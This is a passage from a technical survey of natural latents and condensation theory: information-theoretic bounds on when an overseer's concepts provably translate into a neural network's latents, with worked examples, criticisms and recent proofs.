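The bound follows from splitting the uncertainty about R given M into the part that learning X₁ would remove, I(R;X₁|M), and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(R|X₁). By the chain rule for mutual information, the part that X₁ would remove is at most I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂), and the second term of this sum is at most H(R|X₂). If the mediation error is ε₁ and both redundancy errors are at most ε₂, the bound is ε₁ + 2ε₂, as in Wentworth and Lorell's version.

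### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in two ways.

Since a natural latent is redundant, every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the *minimal* mediator, containing only what any explanation of the dependence must contain. The supplier, for example, is not minimal, because it contains the metal plus an extra distinction.

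Since a natural latent is also a mediator, it determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the *maximal* redundant latent. In a gas, for example, whether the temperature is above or below 50 °C is redundant between two regions, and the temperature determines it.

If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable up to a relabeling of its values. If they are only approximately natural, each leaves little uncertainty about the other. For example, with mediation errors of 0.01 bits and redundancy errors of 0.02 bits, at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain.

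This near-equivalence depends on defining redundancy by entropy. In an earlier version of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell required only that X₁ add nothing to what X₂ reveals about the latent, and vice versa. Under that weaker condition, the bias of a coin flipped many times is a natural latent, but so is the bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future day. The two latents carry the same information about the flips, but the bias doesn't determine the rainfall. The entropy condition excludes the combined latent because nobody can recover the rainfall from the flips. It is still an open question whether every latent that meets the weaker condition has a close counterpart that meets the stronger one.

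The approximate theorem also applies to the inspector and the model, whose Gács–Körner common information was zero. Take their verdicts as X₁ and X₂, and suppose one engineer explains them by the part's true state and another by the inspector's verdict. Both latents are mediators. The inspector's verdict determines itself, and the model's verdict leaves 0.242 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, any exact mediator leaves at most 0.242 bits of uncertainty about the inspector's verdict. The true state leaves 0.144 bits.

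We can convert these bits into error rates, because the best guess of a yes-or-no variable has an error rate of at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. An engineer who knows any exact mediator can therefore guess the inspector's verdict with an error rate of at most 12%, compared with 2% from the true state. Quine's problem remains, since we cannot tell from the verdicts which engineer is right, but the theorem limits how much their explanations can differ.

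However, a small error in bits can hide a rare event completely. If one part in 1,000 will fail dangerously, whether a given part will do so has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. A network could therefore satisfy a guarantee to within 0.05 bits even if its latent carried no information about such failures.

### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under the three premises, the overseer can guarantee translation from every latent the network might use if and only if the overseer's own latent is natural.

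One direction follows from minimality. The network's latent is a mediator by assumption, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

Conversely, suppose the overseer has the guarantee. The network could use X₁ itself as its latent, which is trivially a mediator, as the inspector's verdict was under Wyner's definition. The overseer's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. The network could equally use X₂, so the overseer's latent must also be a function of X₂. The overseer's latent is therefore redundant, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural. If the guarantee allows up to ε bits of uncertainty, the same argument shows that the overseer's latent is redundant to within ε.

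A network can have a concept even if that concept fails the test. In the factory example, suppose the supplier is both the overseer's latent and the network's. Translation between them is perfect, but the overseer could not have counted on it, because a network that tracked only the metal would have predicted the photographs equally well. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, from the network's latent to the overseer's.

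The bound on translation depends only on the redundancy of the overseer's latent and the mediation error of the network's. It doesn't include the overseer's mediation error, so a constant would translate perfectly too. Requiring the overseer's latent to be a mediator rules out such empty concepts.

### Gas temperature and coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Either region contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature precisely, so the temperature is very nearly redundant. Because molecular motion is chaotic, once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the details of the other. The temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. If the pressure can vary independently,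 the natural latent is the pressure and temperature together. An agent might instead explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂ by the full history of every molecule between the two regions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the estimated temperature would still be approximately a function of that history.

For example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and takes the median of each, which is the more common result, heads or tails. She doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. Let R be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second batch usually has the same median.

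Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 0.06, and the uncertainty in these cases is close to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits.

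The general bound counts this error twice, so the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch contributes no error. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, which is below both bounds.

The median isn't a good natural latent. Suppose both batches have mostly heads. If the first has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900, and the median doesn't explain why. The bias does, but we can't estimate it exactly from one batch. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover but leaves some of the dependence between the batches unexplained, and this trade-off limits how small the total error can be.

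If each batch is a single flip, no good natural latent exists. The bias is still a mediator, but one flip provides too little information about it. Grouping the data can help. The proven error bounds grow with the number of observables, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500 than as 1,000 separate observables.

### Do the premises hold for a person and a network?

The theorem is only as useful as its premises, and each is doubtful for a human overseer and a trained network.

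**Agreement.** A classifier that labels photographs "cracked" or "sound" doesn't assign probabilities to the photographs themselves, so the overseer has no distribution to agree with. A language model does assign probabilities to text, but an overseer's probabilities will differ. Approximate agreement isn't enough for the theorem as it stands, because even a tiny change in a distribution can change its natural latents drastically. This is a serious gap because people most need a guarantee for systems that predict better than they do. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops a version that replaces probabilities with the shortest programs that reproduce the data, and examines when two agents that compress data this way arrive at roughly the same categories. That version handles differences in prior beliefs better, but both agents must still have the same data, and finding the shortest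 program is impossible in general.

Whether a system has a natural latent depends on how it is divided into variables, as Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan show in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They imagine two particles on a line that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. To put numbers on this, suppose both are near +10 or both near −10, each with its own independent Gaussian error of size 1. You can tell the side almost perfectly from either position, so the side is an approximate natural latent that carries 1 bit of information. But the same particles can also be described by their average position and the difference between their positions. You can still tell the side from the average, but not from the difference, and these two variables are independent, so the only natural latent left is a constant.

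Wentworth replied that physics makes some divisions better than others. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into neighbouring patches of space and time, and rarely to mix distant patches in one variable. He added that how an agent describes each patch internally doesn't matter, which is correct because relabelling X₁ without loss changes neither mediation nor redundancy. Jenner was only partly persuaded, since physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which mixes all of them. Wentworth's reply is also more convincing for a camera, whose pixels correspond to places, than for a network that learns from text.

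**Mediation.** A single human concept rarely explains everything that two observations have in common. Two photographs of the same cracked part also share its shape, its rust and the lighting, so they are far from independent given "cracked". The overseer's whole collection of concepts might come closer to mediating between them, but the theorem would then apply to the collection, not to "cracked" alone. Condensation is a theory of how to divide such a collection into separate concepts.

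On the network's side, a classifier's last layer probably isn't a mediator either, because training tends to remove information that doesn't affect the label. For a language model, all the activations stored while processing the first half of a text form an exact mediator, because the model's predictions for the second half depend on the first half only through them. But these activations are computed from the first half, and any redundant concept is by definition a function of the first half alone. The theorem then adds little, and the overseer can't use it to determine whether any particular layer or neuron carries the concept.

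*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports converging internal geometry in neural networks across fourteen studies that cover vision, language, reinforcement learning and other areas. It calls this convergence an empirical regularity, not a theorem with known sufficient conditions. Natural latents do come with a theorem, but nobody has verified its conditions for a person and a large network.

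### Criticism of the wider programme

The theorem is part of a longer research programme in which Wentworth tries to establish the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, complicated systems have small summaries, and many different minds learn to use the same ones. Most of the published criticism dates from 2023 and concerns earlier results, so some of it no longer applies.

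One such result, the *telephone theorem*, concerns information passed along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. As the chain becomes infinitely long, only information that each step preserves perfectly survives. Jenner and colleagues objected that useful concepts apply at finite distances. A rotating gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Nate Soares, who had pursued similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to a related theorem that required infinitely many variables. He had hoped to use it to understand concepts such as "window", but there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and said he had underestimated how hard they would be. The natural latent theorem largely answers this objection because it works with two observables and explicit errors.

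Another objection, from Jenner and colleagues, still applies in full. Information theory ignores how a system encodes its information and how much computation it takes to decode it. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that loses no information but is practically impossible to reverse. If a network stored the overseer's concept in this form, the concept would be an exact function of the network's latent, so the theorem would be satisfied, but the overseer could not read the concept in practice. Wentworth agreed completely and said he was working on the problem. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier version gives a milder case, in which a powerful system replaces the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of tree types. The catalogue still contains the information, but extracting it takes further work.

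Jenner and colleagues also list claims that no theorem supported:

- No result showed that learning systems tend to acquire natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell have since offered an informal argument. A system with limited internal bandwidth should favour minimal mediators, and a system that has to tolerate the loss of individual inputs should favour redundant variables. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.
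- No result showed that the shared information divides into distinct concepts. Every part of a gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, but it also reveals any weighted sum of the two, which no one would call a concept. The natural latent is the entire package, and the theorem doesn't single out "speed" within it.
- No result showed that the summaries are small. Wentworth had described this as basically proven, and he conceded that he had been overexcited.

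Soares took the last point further. Wentworth had relied on a generalization of a classical theorem in statistics, which states that data with a small sufficient summary must follow a distribution of a particularly simple form. Soares argued that this assumes what needs explaining, namely why small summaries exist at all. Wentworth acknowledged a large gap. The 2025 theorem leaves a similar question open, because it describes what follows if a natural latent exists but gives no reason to expect one for most human concepts. Soares suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. If he is right, an overseer and a network could use different concepts even if all of those concepts were natural.

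The critics also complained about the lack of experiments, since Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He replied that he had run simple checks on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, not to produce a defensible proof. Jenner later reviewed the critique and stood by its objections. He observed that interest in natural abstractions seemed to have declined, but he was unsure whether researchers had become more pessimistic or had moved to other topics.

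In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth said that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He wants to complete the underlying theory of agency before turning to applications.

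## How large the errors must be, and which guarantees survive them

The translation theorem allows for errors, but its guarantee weakens as they grow, so an overseer needs to know how small the errors can be for a given pair of views. A 2026 series of forum posts, beginning with *Introduction*, gives the exact answer for Gaussian variables. X and Y again stand for the two views. The natural latent conditions are the same whether X and Y are what two parties see or two parts of the world that both parties predict.

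### Why noise rules out exact natural latents

As we have seen, an exact natural latent exists only when the three classical measures agree. The reason is easy to state in bits. An exact natural latent Λ carries at least C(X;Y) bits about the views because it is a mediator, and at most K(X;Y) bits because each view determines it:

C(X;Y) ≤ I(X,Y;Λ) ≤ K(X;Y)

But K is never larger than C, so the two must be equal.

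This equality almost always fails when there is noise. If every combination of values can occur, K is 0, so an exact natural latent would require C to be 0 too, which happens only if the views are independent. For the inspector and the model, K is 0 and C is 0.955 bits, so no latent over their verdicts is exactly natural. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

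### Two ways to measure redundancy

The Gaussian posts measure the redundancy error of X by I(Λ;Y|X), which is how much Y would add to our knowledge of Λ once we have X. Wentworth and Lorell's paper uses the entropy H(Λ|X), which is all the uncertainty about Λ that X leaves. The two are related as follows:

H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y)

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if we had both views. In the factory, let Λ be the true state of the part. The inspector's verdict leaves 0.144 bits of uncertainty about Λ. Adding the model's verdict would remove 0.099 of these bits, leaving 0.045 as the last term. The posts count only the 0.099 bits as error, while the paper counts all 0.144.

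The entropy condition fails completely for a latent on a continuous scale, such as the length of a crack, because no measurement fixes every decimal place and specifying the exact length takes infinitely many bits. The posts' measure can still be small, since it does not count decimal places that neither view reveals.

Latents that meet the weaker condition are called *stochastic* natural latents, and those that meet the entropy condition are called *deterministic* natural latents. Only the stochastic kind can include irrelevant information, such as the rainfall in Honolulu. Wentworth and Lorell switched to the entropy condition because, under the weaker one, every result in an earlier version of their paper had needed an "ugly and confusing caveat".

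Since the entropy is never smaller than the posts' measure, any lower limit on the weaker error also applies to the stronger one.

### The sum rule

The two redundancy errors and the mediation error are not independent of one another. For any two views and any latent:

I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ)

The proof uses only the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us add up information in any order.

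1. What both views reveal about Λ is what Y reveals plus what X then adds. The first redundancy error is therefore I(Λ;X|Y) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(Λ;Y).
2. What Λ and X together reveal about Y can be split in two ways, depending on which comes first: I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ). The second redundancy error is therefore I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).
3. When we add the two errors, I(Λ;Y) cancels and the sum rule remains.

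In words, the total redundancy error is the information that the latent carries beyond what the views share, plus the dependence that it leaves unexplained. The two classical gaps reappear when we set one kind of error to zero:

- With no mediation error, Λ carries at least C bits, so the redundancy errors add up to at least C − I. For the inspector and the model, this is 0.955 − 0.758 = 0.197 bits.
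- With no redundancy error, Λ carries at most K bits, so the mediation error is at least I − K. For the inspector and the model, this is the whole 0.758 bits, and a constant does as well as anything else.

The true state of the part reaches the first limit, with a redundancy error of 0.099 bits for each view and no mediation error.

### The trade-off for Gaussian views

Most latents worth using will have some of each error. At a fixed mediation error, I(X;Y) and I(X;Y|Λ) in the sum rule are both fixed, so the way to reduce the redundancy errors is to find the latent that carries the least information. This is the *relaxed Wyner problem*, which allows the latent to leave up to γ bits of dependence unexplained:

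C_γ(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ), over all Λ with I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ γ

Wyner proposed this relaxation himself, but it is hard to solve. A mixture of two latents that each meet the constraint may violate it, so standard methods for convex optimization don't apply. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved it for jointly Gaussian variables by proving that some Gaussian latent is always optimal. Let ρ be the correlation between the views, taken as positive, and let r be the correlation that corresponds to γ bits of mutual information, so that γ = −½ log₂(1 − r²). For r up to ρ, their result is:

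C_γ(X;Y) = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))]

If we subtract I(X;Y) and add γ, as the sum rule requires, the factors 1 − ρ and 1 − r cancel. The redundancy errors then add up to at least log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)), so the larger of the two satisfies:

redundancy error ≥ ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r))

Suppose again that the inspector and the model each estimate the length of a crack, with a correlation of 0.9. They share 1.198 bits.

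| Correlation left unexplained (r) | Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error per view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.274 |
| 0.474 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.7 | 0.486 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0 |

All errors are in bits. The first concession, leaving 0.068 bits unexplained (less than 6% of what the views share), helps the most, reducing the redundancy error by about 41%.

The latent that achieves these values slightly modifies Wyner's. Each estimate is still a multiple of Λ plus an error, but the two errors now have correlation r. In the third row, the multiplier is 0.9 and r is 0.474.

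That row gives the smallest value that all three errors can have at once. Setting the mediation and redundancy errors equal gives r = ρ/(1 + ρ), and no latent over these two views is natural to within less than 0.183 bits. The network might use X alone or Y alone as its latent, since either is an exact mediator. If the overseer's latent leaves at most 0.183 bits of dependence unexplained, at least one of those choices leaves at least 0.183 bits of uncertainty about the overseer's latent, so no theorem could guarantee a better translation in this case.

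As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error with full mediation rises towards 0.5 bits, and the balanced error rises towards 0.208 bits. Both drop to zero only when the views are identical. The errors persist because even two nearly perfect estimates have independent errors, so averaging them removes about half the variance that one alone leaves. Halving the variance of a Gaussian provides half a bit of information, however small the variance was. With full mediation and a correlation of 0.9, for example, one estimate leaves a variance of 0.1 in Λ, and the second reduces it to 0.053.

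The same thing happens with Carol's coin, even though it isn't Gaussian. Her second batch of flips doubles her data about the bias, so it adds about half a bit even if each batch is very long. But when noise sometimes reverses a yes-or-no verdict, the gap between C and I vanishes as reversals become rarer. So "cracked or sound" can become an almost exact natural latent, but the length of the crack cannot.

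We know much less about such verdicts between the two extremes. According to *Common Information Components Analysis* (2020), explicit formulas for the relaxed problem are unknown for most distributions. For tables like the inspector's, with even odds and symmetric errors, researchers had only a bound and a conjecture.

These are forum results about a toy case, and *Introduction* describes them that way. The sum rule holds for every distribution and can be checked in three lines. Sula and Gastpar proved the hard step in the Gaussian formula. But neither an inspector's judgments nor a network's activations are jointly Gaussian in general, so the figures of 0.183 and 0.463 bits don't apply to them.

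### Views with many features

An inspector and a model usually compare more than one quantity. For Gaussian views with many dimensions, canonical correlation analysis splits the views into independent pairs of features, each with its own correlation. Sula and Gastpar show that the optimal latent divides the permitted mediation error among these pairs using a single level r. For pairs with a correlation above r, the latent explains just enough to reduce the remaining correlation to r. It leaves out pairs with a correlation below r.

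For example, suppose the two views have a correlation of 0.9 for the length of a crack, 0.6 for its depth and 0.3 for the roughness of its edge, and that these three features are independent. At a level of 0.5, the latent contains length and depth but nothing about roughness. The total mediation error is 0.483 bits, of which roughness contributes 0.068. If the overseer tolerates more error and the level rises to 0.7, the latent contains only length.

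*Introduction* calls this level the "waterline". It also predicts that as observers move apart, their shared concept will lose features one at a time instead of blurring gradually, because the correlations between observers usually fall with distance. This could be tested on the representations that networks learn, but so far it is an extrapolation from the Gaussian model.

### When the agents only nearly agree

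All the limits so far assume a single distribution over the views, and the translation theorem assumes that the overseer and the network share it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that the theorem's assumption can't be weakened to require only a small KL divergence between their distributions.

Suppose a cable takes in a message X of one million random bits and outputs Y. One agent is almost certain that the cable copies the message perfectly. The other is almost certain that the cable is broken and outputs random bits unrelated to X. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

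- For the first agent, the message is a natural latent. It is an exact mediator, and its redundancy error is less than a billionth of a bit.
- For the second agent, a constant is a natural latent. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is also less than a billionth of a bit.

The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, but one latent carries a million bits about the views and the other none. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, the difference between the latents can grow exponentially relative to the divergence, even as both latents get closer to being exactly natural.

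The two agents expect completely different outputs, and their distributions are close only compared with the size of the system, which has two million bits of observations. After seeing just 50 output bits match the input, the second agent would consider both hypotheses equally likely. So an overseer whose predictions have a small KL divergence from the network's has no guarantee of translation, even if both use natural latents.

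Some commenters doubted that this is a defect. One argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change a person's concepts drastically, since a short scientific paper can overturn a researcher's entire understanding of the brain. This commenter also doubted that people and language models differ in the way these two agents do. They suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and weigh the hypotheses against each other.

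That suggestion works well for the cable. The latent is "broken" if the cable is broken, and otherwise it is "working" together with the message. It is an exact mediator under either hypothesis. Given X or Y alone, the only uncertainty about the latent is whether the cable works, which is at most one bit and is negligible for both agents. Both could therefore use this natural latent, even though the latents they chose themselves had nothing in common. A later forum result also supports the suggestion. If a latent stays approximately natural when we change the weights of several hypotheses, it is also approximately natural under each of them. But this helps only if the overseer and the network use the same hypotheses, which is another form of the agreement that the theorem requires.

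*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers three other remedies. The first is to measure closeness differently, although KL divergence fits best with the rest of the theory. The second is to assume a single true distribution that both agents approximate. The third is to build the latent by *resampling*, drawing a fresh value of each view from its distribution given the other. The two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what a given value implies about the views. A July 2024 addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for all distributions, but the bound grows with the number of variables, and the post calls it mediocre. When the views are nearly independent, a resampled latent is also mostly random noise, so it fails the entropy condition.

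### Can a deterministic latent always replace a stochastic one?

The weaker redundancy condition allows constructions such as resampling, but the entropy condition gives the better guarantee. Ideally, an overseer could find a stochastic natural latent and then replace it with a deterministic one that is almost as good.

This is always possible in the exact case, because any exact stochastic natural latent amounts to the common part plus irrelevant noise, and we can discard the noise. Approximate latents are harder, because removing the noise can also weaken mediation, as it did when we rounded the bias of Carol's coin. The question is whether there is always a compromise whose errors are at most a fixed multiple of the original ones.

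In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof and said that a factor of two or three would be fine. On 22 August they closed the bounty and announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They believed their proof gave a factor of 9.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof to improve its factor and, after about 20 hours, found that one step could increase the error without limit. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step and marked the proof as invalid. The translation theorem was unaffected because it assumes the entropy condition.

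Harwood and Gillen then searched numerically for counterexamples. For two yes-or-no views, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and they came close to proving this for views with even odds. Views with three values gave similar ratios. They also tried to prove the general claim using only the simplest deterministic latents, a constant or a copy of one view. A commenter showed that this can't work, because if two long strings of random bits have the same first half and unrelated second halves, the first half is an exact natural latent, but a constant and a copy both have large errors.

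In August 2026, Lorell published *Redux*, a new proof he produced with the help of AI models and wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two views with finitely many values. For any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the original total. A computer check doesn't show that the theorem is the intended one, but someone who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof covers that version too. In the comments, others reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two views. Another contribution put the best possible factor at no less than about 1.948, slightly above the ratios that Harwood and Gillen had found.

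So a deterministic counterpart always exists for finite views, but how good it must be is still open. *Introduction* claims a similar result for Gaussian views, which the Lean proof doesn't directly cover.

One commenter wanted a stricter theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains at least as much of the dependence as the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors may grow. That theorem is false, and the AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample that we can apply to the inspector's table. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals the inspector's verdict 10% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.682 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.024 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.758 bits, which is more than the stricter theorem allows. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.242 bits, ten times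 the stochastic latent's total. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the verdict less often.

The proven factors are also too large to help with noisy verdicts. The errors for the true state of the part add up to 0.197 bits, so a factor of 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error below 19 bits. The inspector's own verdict is already a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.242 bits.

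## Condensation: dividing a description into many shared concepts

A natural latent puts everything that a set of observables has in common into a single variable. A single variable is too coarse for an overseer with many concepts, because different concepts apply to different parts of what the overseer sees.

Suppose the factory makes four parts per shift, either all from steel or all from brass. It casts parts 1 and 2 in one tray and parts 3 and 4 in another, and each tray leaves either a round or a square stamp on its parts. Each part also comes out either cracked or sound. These seven facts are independent, and the two possibilities for each are equally likely. X₁ to X₄ are photographs of the four parts, each showing the part's metal, its stamp and any crack.

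No latent is natural over all four photographs. The metal is redundant, but it doesn't explain why parts 1 and 2 have the same stamp. The metal together with both stamps explains all the dependence, but a photograph of part 1 doesn't show the other tray's stamp. No other latent works either, because Wentworth and Lorell's rule that the common part must explain all the dependence also applies to more than two observables, and here the common part is only the metal.

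Smaller groups of photographs do have natural latents. The natural latent for parts 1 and 2 is the metal and the stamp together, and for parts 1 and 3 it is the metal alone. *Condensation*, a theory Sam Eisenstat introduced in 2025, describes all these overlapping concepts in one model and addresses when two agents' models must agree.

### Latents with a scope

Eisenstat's *latent variable models* have one latent Λ_S for every non-empty set S of observables. We can call S the latent's *scope*, the set of observables it contributes to. The only requirement is that each observable is a function of the latents whose scope includes it.

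Four photographs allow 15 different scopes, but most of these latents can be constants. The obvious model of the factory uses seven:

- the metal, with scope {1, 2, 3, 4}
- one stamp with scope {1, 2} and another with scope {3, 4}
- one latent for each part that records whether it is cracked, with only that part in its scope.

Many other models meet the requirement, including one that stores each photograph in its own latent. Eisenstat chooses between them by how efficiently they answer questions. Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total text fetched, so a good set of notebooks puts shared material in one notebook and keeps irrelevant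 material out of it.

The *conditioned score* measures this cost in bits. For a question about a set A of observables, it is:

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose scope T contains S and more), summed over all scopes S that overlap A

The score conditions on the broader notebooks because the clerk always fetches them along with the narrower ones and can use them to read the narrower ones. For example, if 90% of steel parts had a round stamp and 90% of brass parts a square one, recording a stamp would take only 0.469 bits once the metal was known, instead of 1 bit. A variant called the simple score leaves out this reduction.

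The score is at least H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observables in question, because the retrieved latents must determine them. The table compares four models of the factory with this minimum.

| Photographs in question | Minimum | Hierarchy | Sequence | One vector | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
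| 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| All four | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |

All values are in bits. The hierarchy is the model with seven latents, and it is the only model that reaches the minimum every time. The sequence model starts with photograph 1 and then adds whatever is new in each later photograph, so a question about photograph 4 requires everything before it. The one-vector model stores all seven facts in a single latent that contributes to every photograph. The last model stores the photographs separately, which works well for questions about one part but repeats the metal and the stamps when a question concerns several parts.

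### Clusters of points

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) makes the same comparison for 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters in two groups. Clusters in the same group have centres close together, and all four clusters have roughly the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

An autoregressive model, which generates each point from all earlier ones, scores perfectly on the first point but badly on most other sets. A second model, a neural network, turns one random vector into all 36 points, as many image generators do with pixels. It scores well on the complete set but badly on most smaller sets, because answering a question about even one point requires the whole vector.

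The third model is a hierarchy with latents for the common shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster, plus separate noise for each point. Its scores are much closer to the minimum for most sets, but they don't reach it. A single point shows only roughly where its cluster is, and the remaining uncertainty adds to the score, as it did with the bias of Carol's coin.

### When condensation is perfect

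A model is a *perfect condensation* if its score equals the minimum for every set of observables. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026) splits any excess over the minimum into two terms, neither of which can be negative:

score(A) − H(X_A) = D(P‖Q) + H(Λ_A|X_A)

Λ_A is the set of all latents that a question about A retrieves, and P is their actual distribution. Q is the distribution they would have if each latent depended on the others only through latents whose scope strictly contains its own. The first term therefore measures how much dependence between the latents the hierarchy leaves unexplained. The second term is the uncertainty about the retrieved latents that remains after seeing the observables in A.

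For a perfect condensation, both terms must be zero for every A. Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 states this as two conditions:

1. Each latent is a function of every single observable in its scope.
2. Once we know the latents above a given latent, meaning those whose scope contains its own and more, it is independent of all others except those below it.

These conditions rarely hold exactly. With only two observables, they require an exact natural latent, so the inspector's and the model's noisy verdicts have no perfect condensation. Perfect condensation can also fail without noise, as it does for three fair bits where any two are independent and together determine the third. Because the bits are pairwise independent, any latent with more than one bit in its scope would have to be a constant. Each bit then needs its own latent, and a question about all three takes 3 bits when the minimum is 2.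 Demski notes that for some variables even approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

### What two condensations share

Theorem 5.15 concerns two perfect condensations of the same observables. For any scope, the latent with that scope and all the latents above it in one condensation together determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa.

The individual latents need not match. Suppose the factory intended the round stamp for steel and the square stamp for brass, but now uses either at random. An overseer's latent for parts 1 and 2 is "round or square", while a network's is "intended for this metal or not". Both models are perfect condensations. Since the metal and the stamp are independent and each is equally likely to take either of its two values, the two latents share no information, but each determines the other once we know the metal. An overseer who searched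 the network for a variable matching "round or square" would find nothing at this scope unless they also took the metal into account.

This complication does not arise at the top of the hierarchy, because no latent is broader than the one there. The overseer's and the network's latents for the metal are therefore the same up to a relabelling.

Theorem 6.8 extends the result to imperfect condensations, in which information about one concept may leak into its neighbours. It lets us choose a somewhat larger group of latents from the second model, rather than requiring an exact match between two combinations, and bounds how uncertain we remain about the first model's concept once we know that group. Gillen and Chiang explain that the bound depends partly on how far the latents violate the hierarchy, measured by conditional mutual information. The guarantee holds even when the scores are not minimal,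 but it is less specific, because the larger the group we need, the less we learn about where the network stores the overseer's concept.

Condensation also partly resolves the objection by Jenner and colleagues that a natural latent for a gear would package its speed and temperature together. If a neighbouring gear always has the same temperature but turns independently, temperature has a broader scope than speed, so the theory separates them. But if the observables include only one gear, both have the same scope, and the theory provides no basis for preferring "speed" to any other way of dividing the package.

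### Almost perfect condensation

The requirement that every single observable reveal each latent in full is too strict for many useful concepts. Eisenstat has since proposed a weaker one, *almost perfect condensation*, with three conditions:

- **Size:** the model does not involve too many latents.
- **Reconstruction:** any set that contains more than k of the observables in a latent's scope reveals that latent and those above it to within ε bits.
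- **Independence:** if two collections of latents each include everything above their members, they are independent given the latents they have in common, to within ε bits.

His example uses dice drawn at random from a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of a few rolls, such as one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The latents are the dice's biases. Each observation also has its own latent, which records whatever the biases don't determine.

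Suppose half the dice are fair and half roll a six half the time. One roll of a single die leaves 0.907 bits of uncertainty about which kind it is, but 100 rolls leave less than 0.002 bits. Sums of two dice are less informative, so reaching the same certainty takes more observations. The biases can therefore meet the reconstruction condition if k is large enough, even though they would badly fail the test for perfect condensation.

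*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* proves that if the score is within ε bits of its minimum for every set, the reconstruction and independence conditions also hold to within ε. The converse is false in general, and the dice example is a counterexample. The converse requires a stronger form of reconstruction, in which the observables in the set reveal every latent that contributes to any of them.

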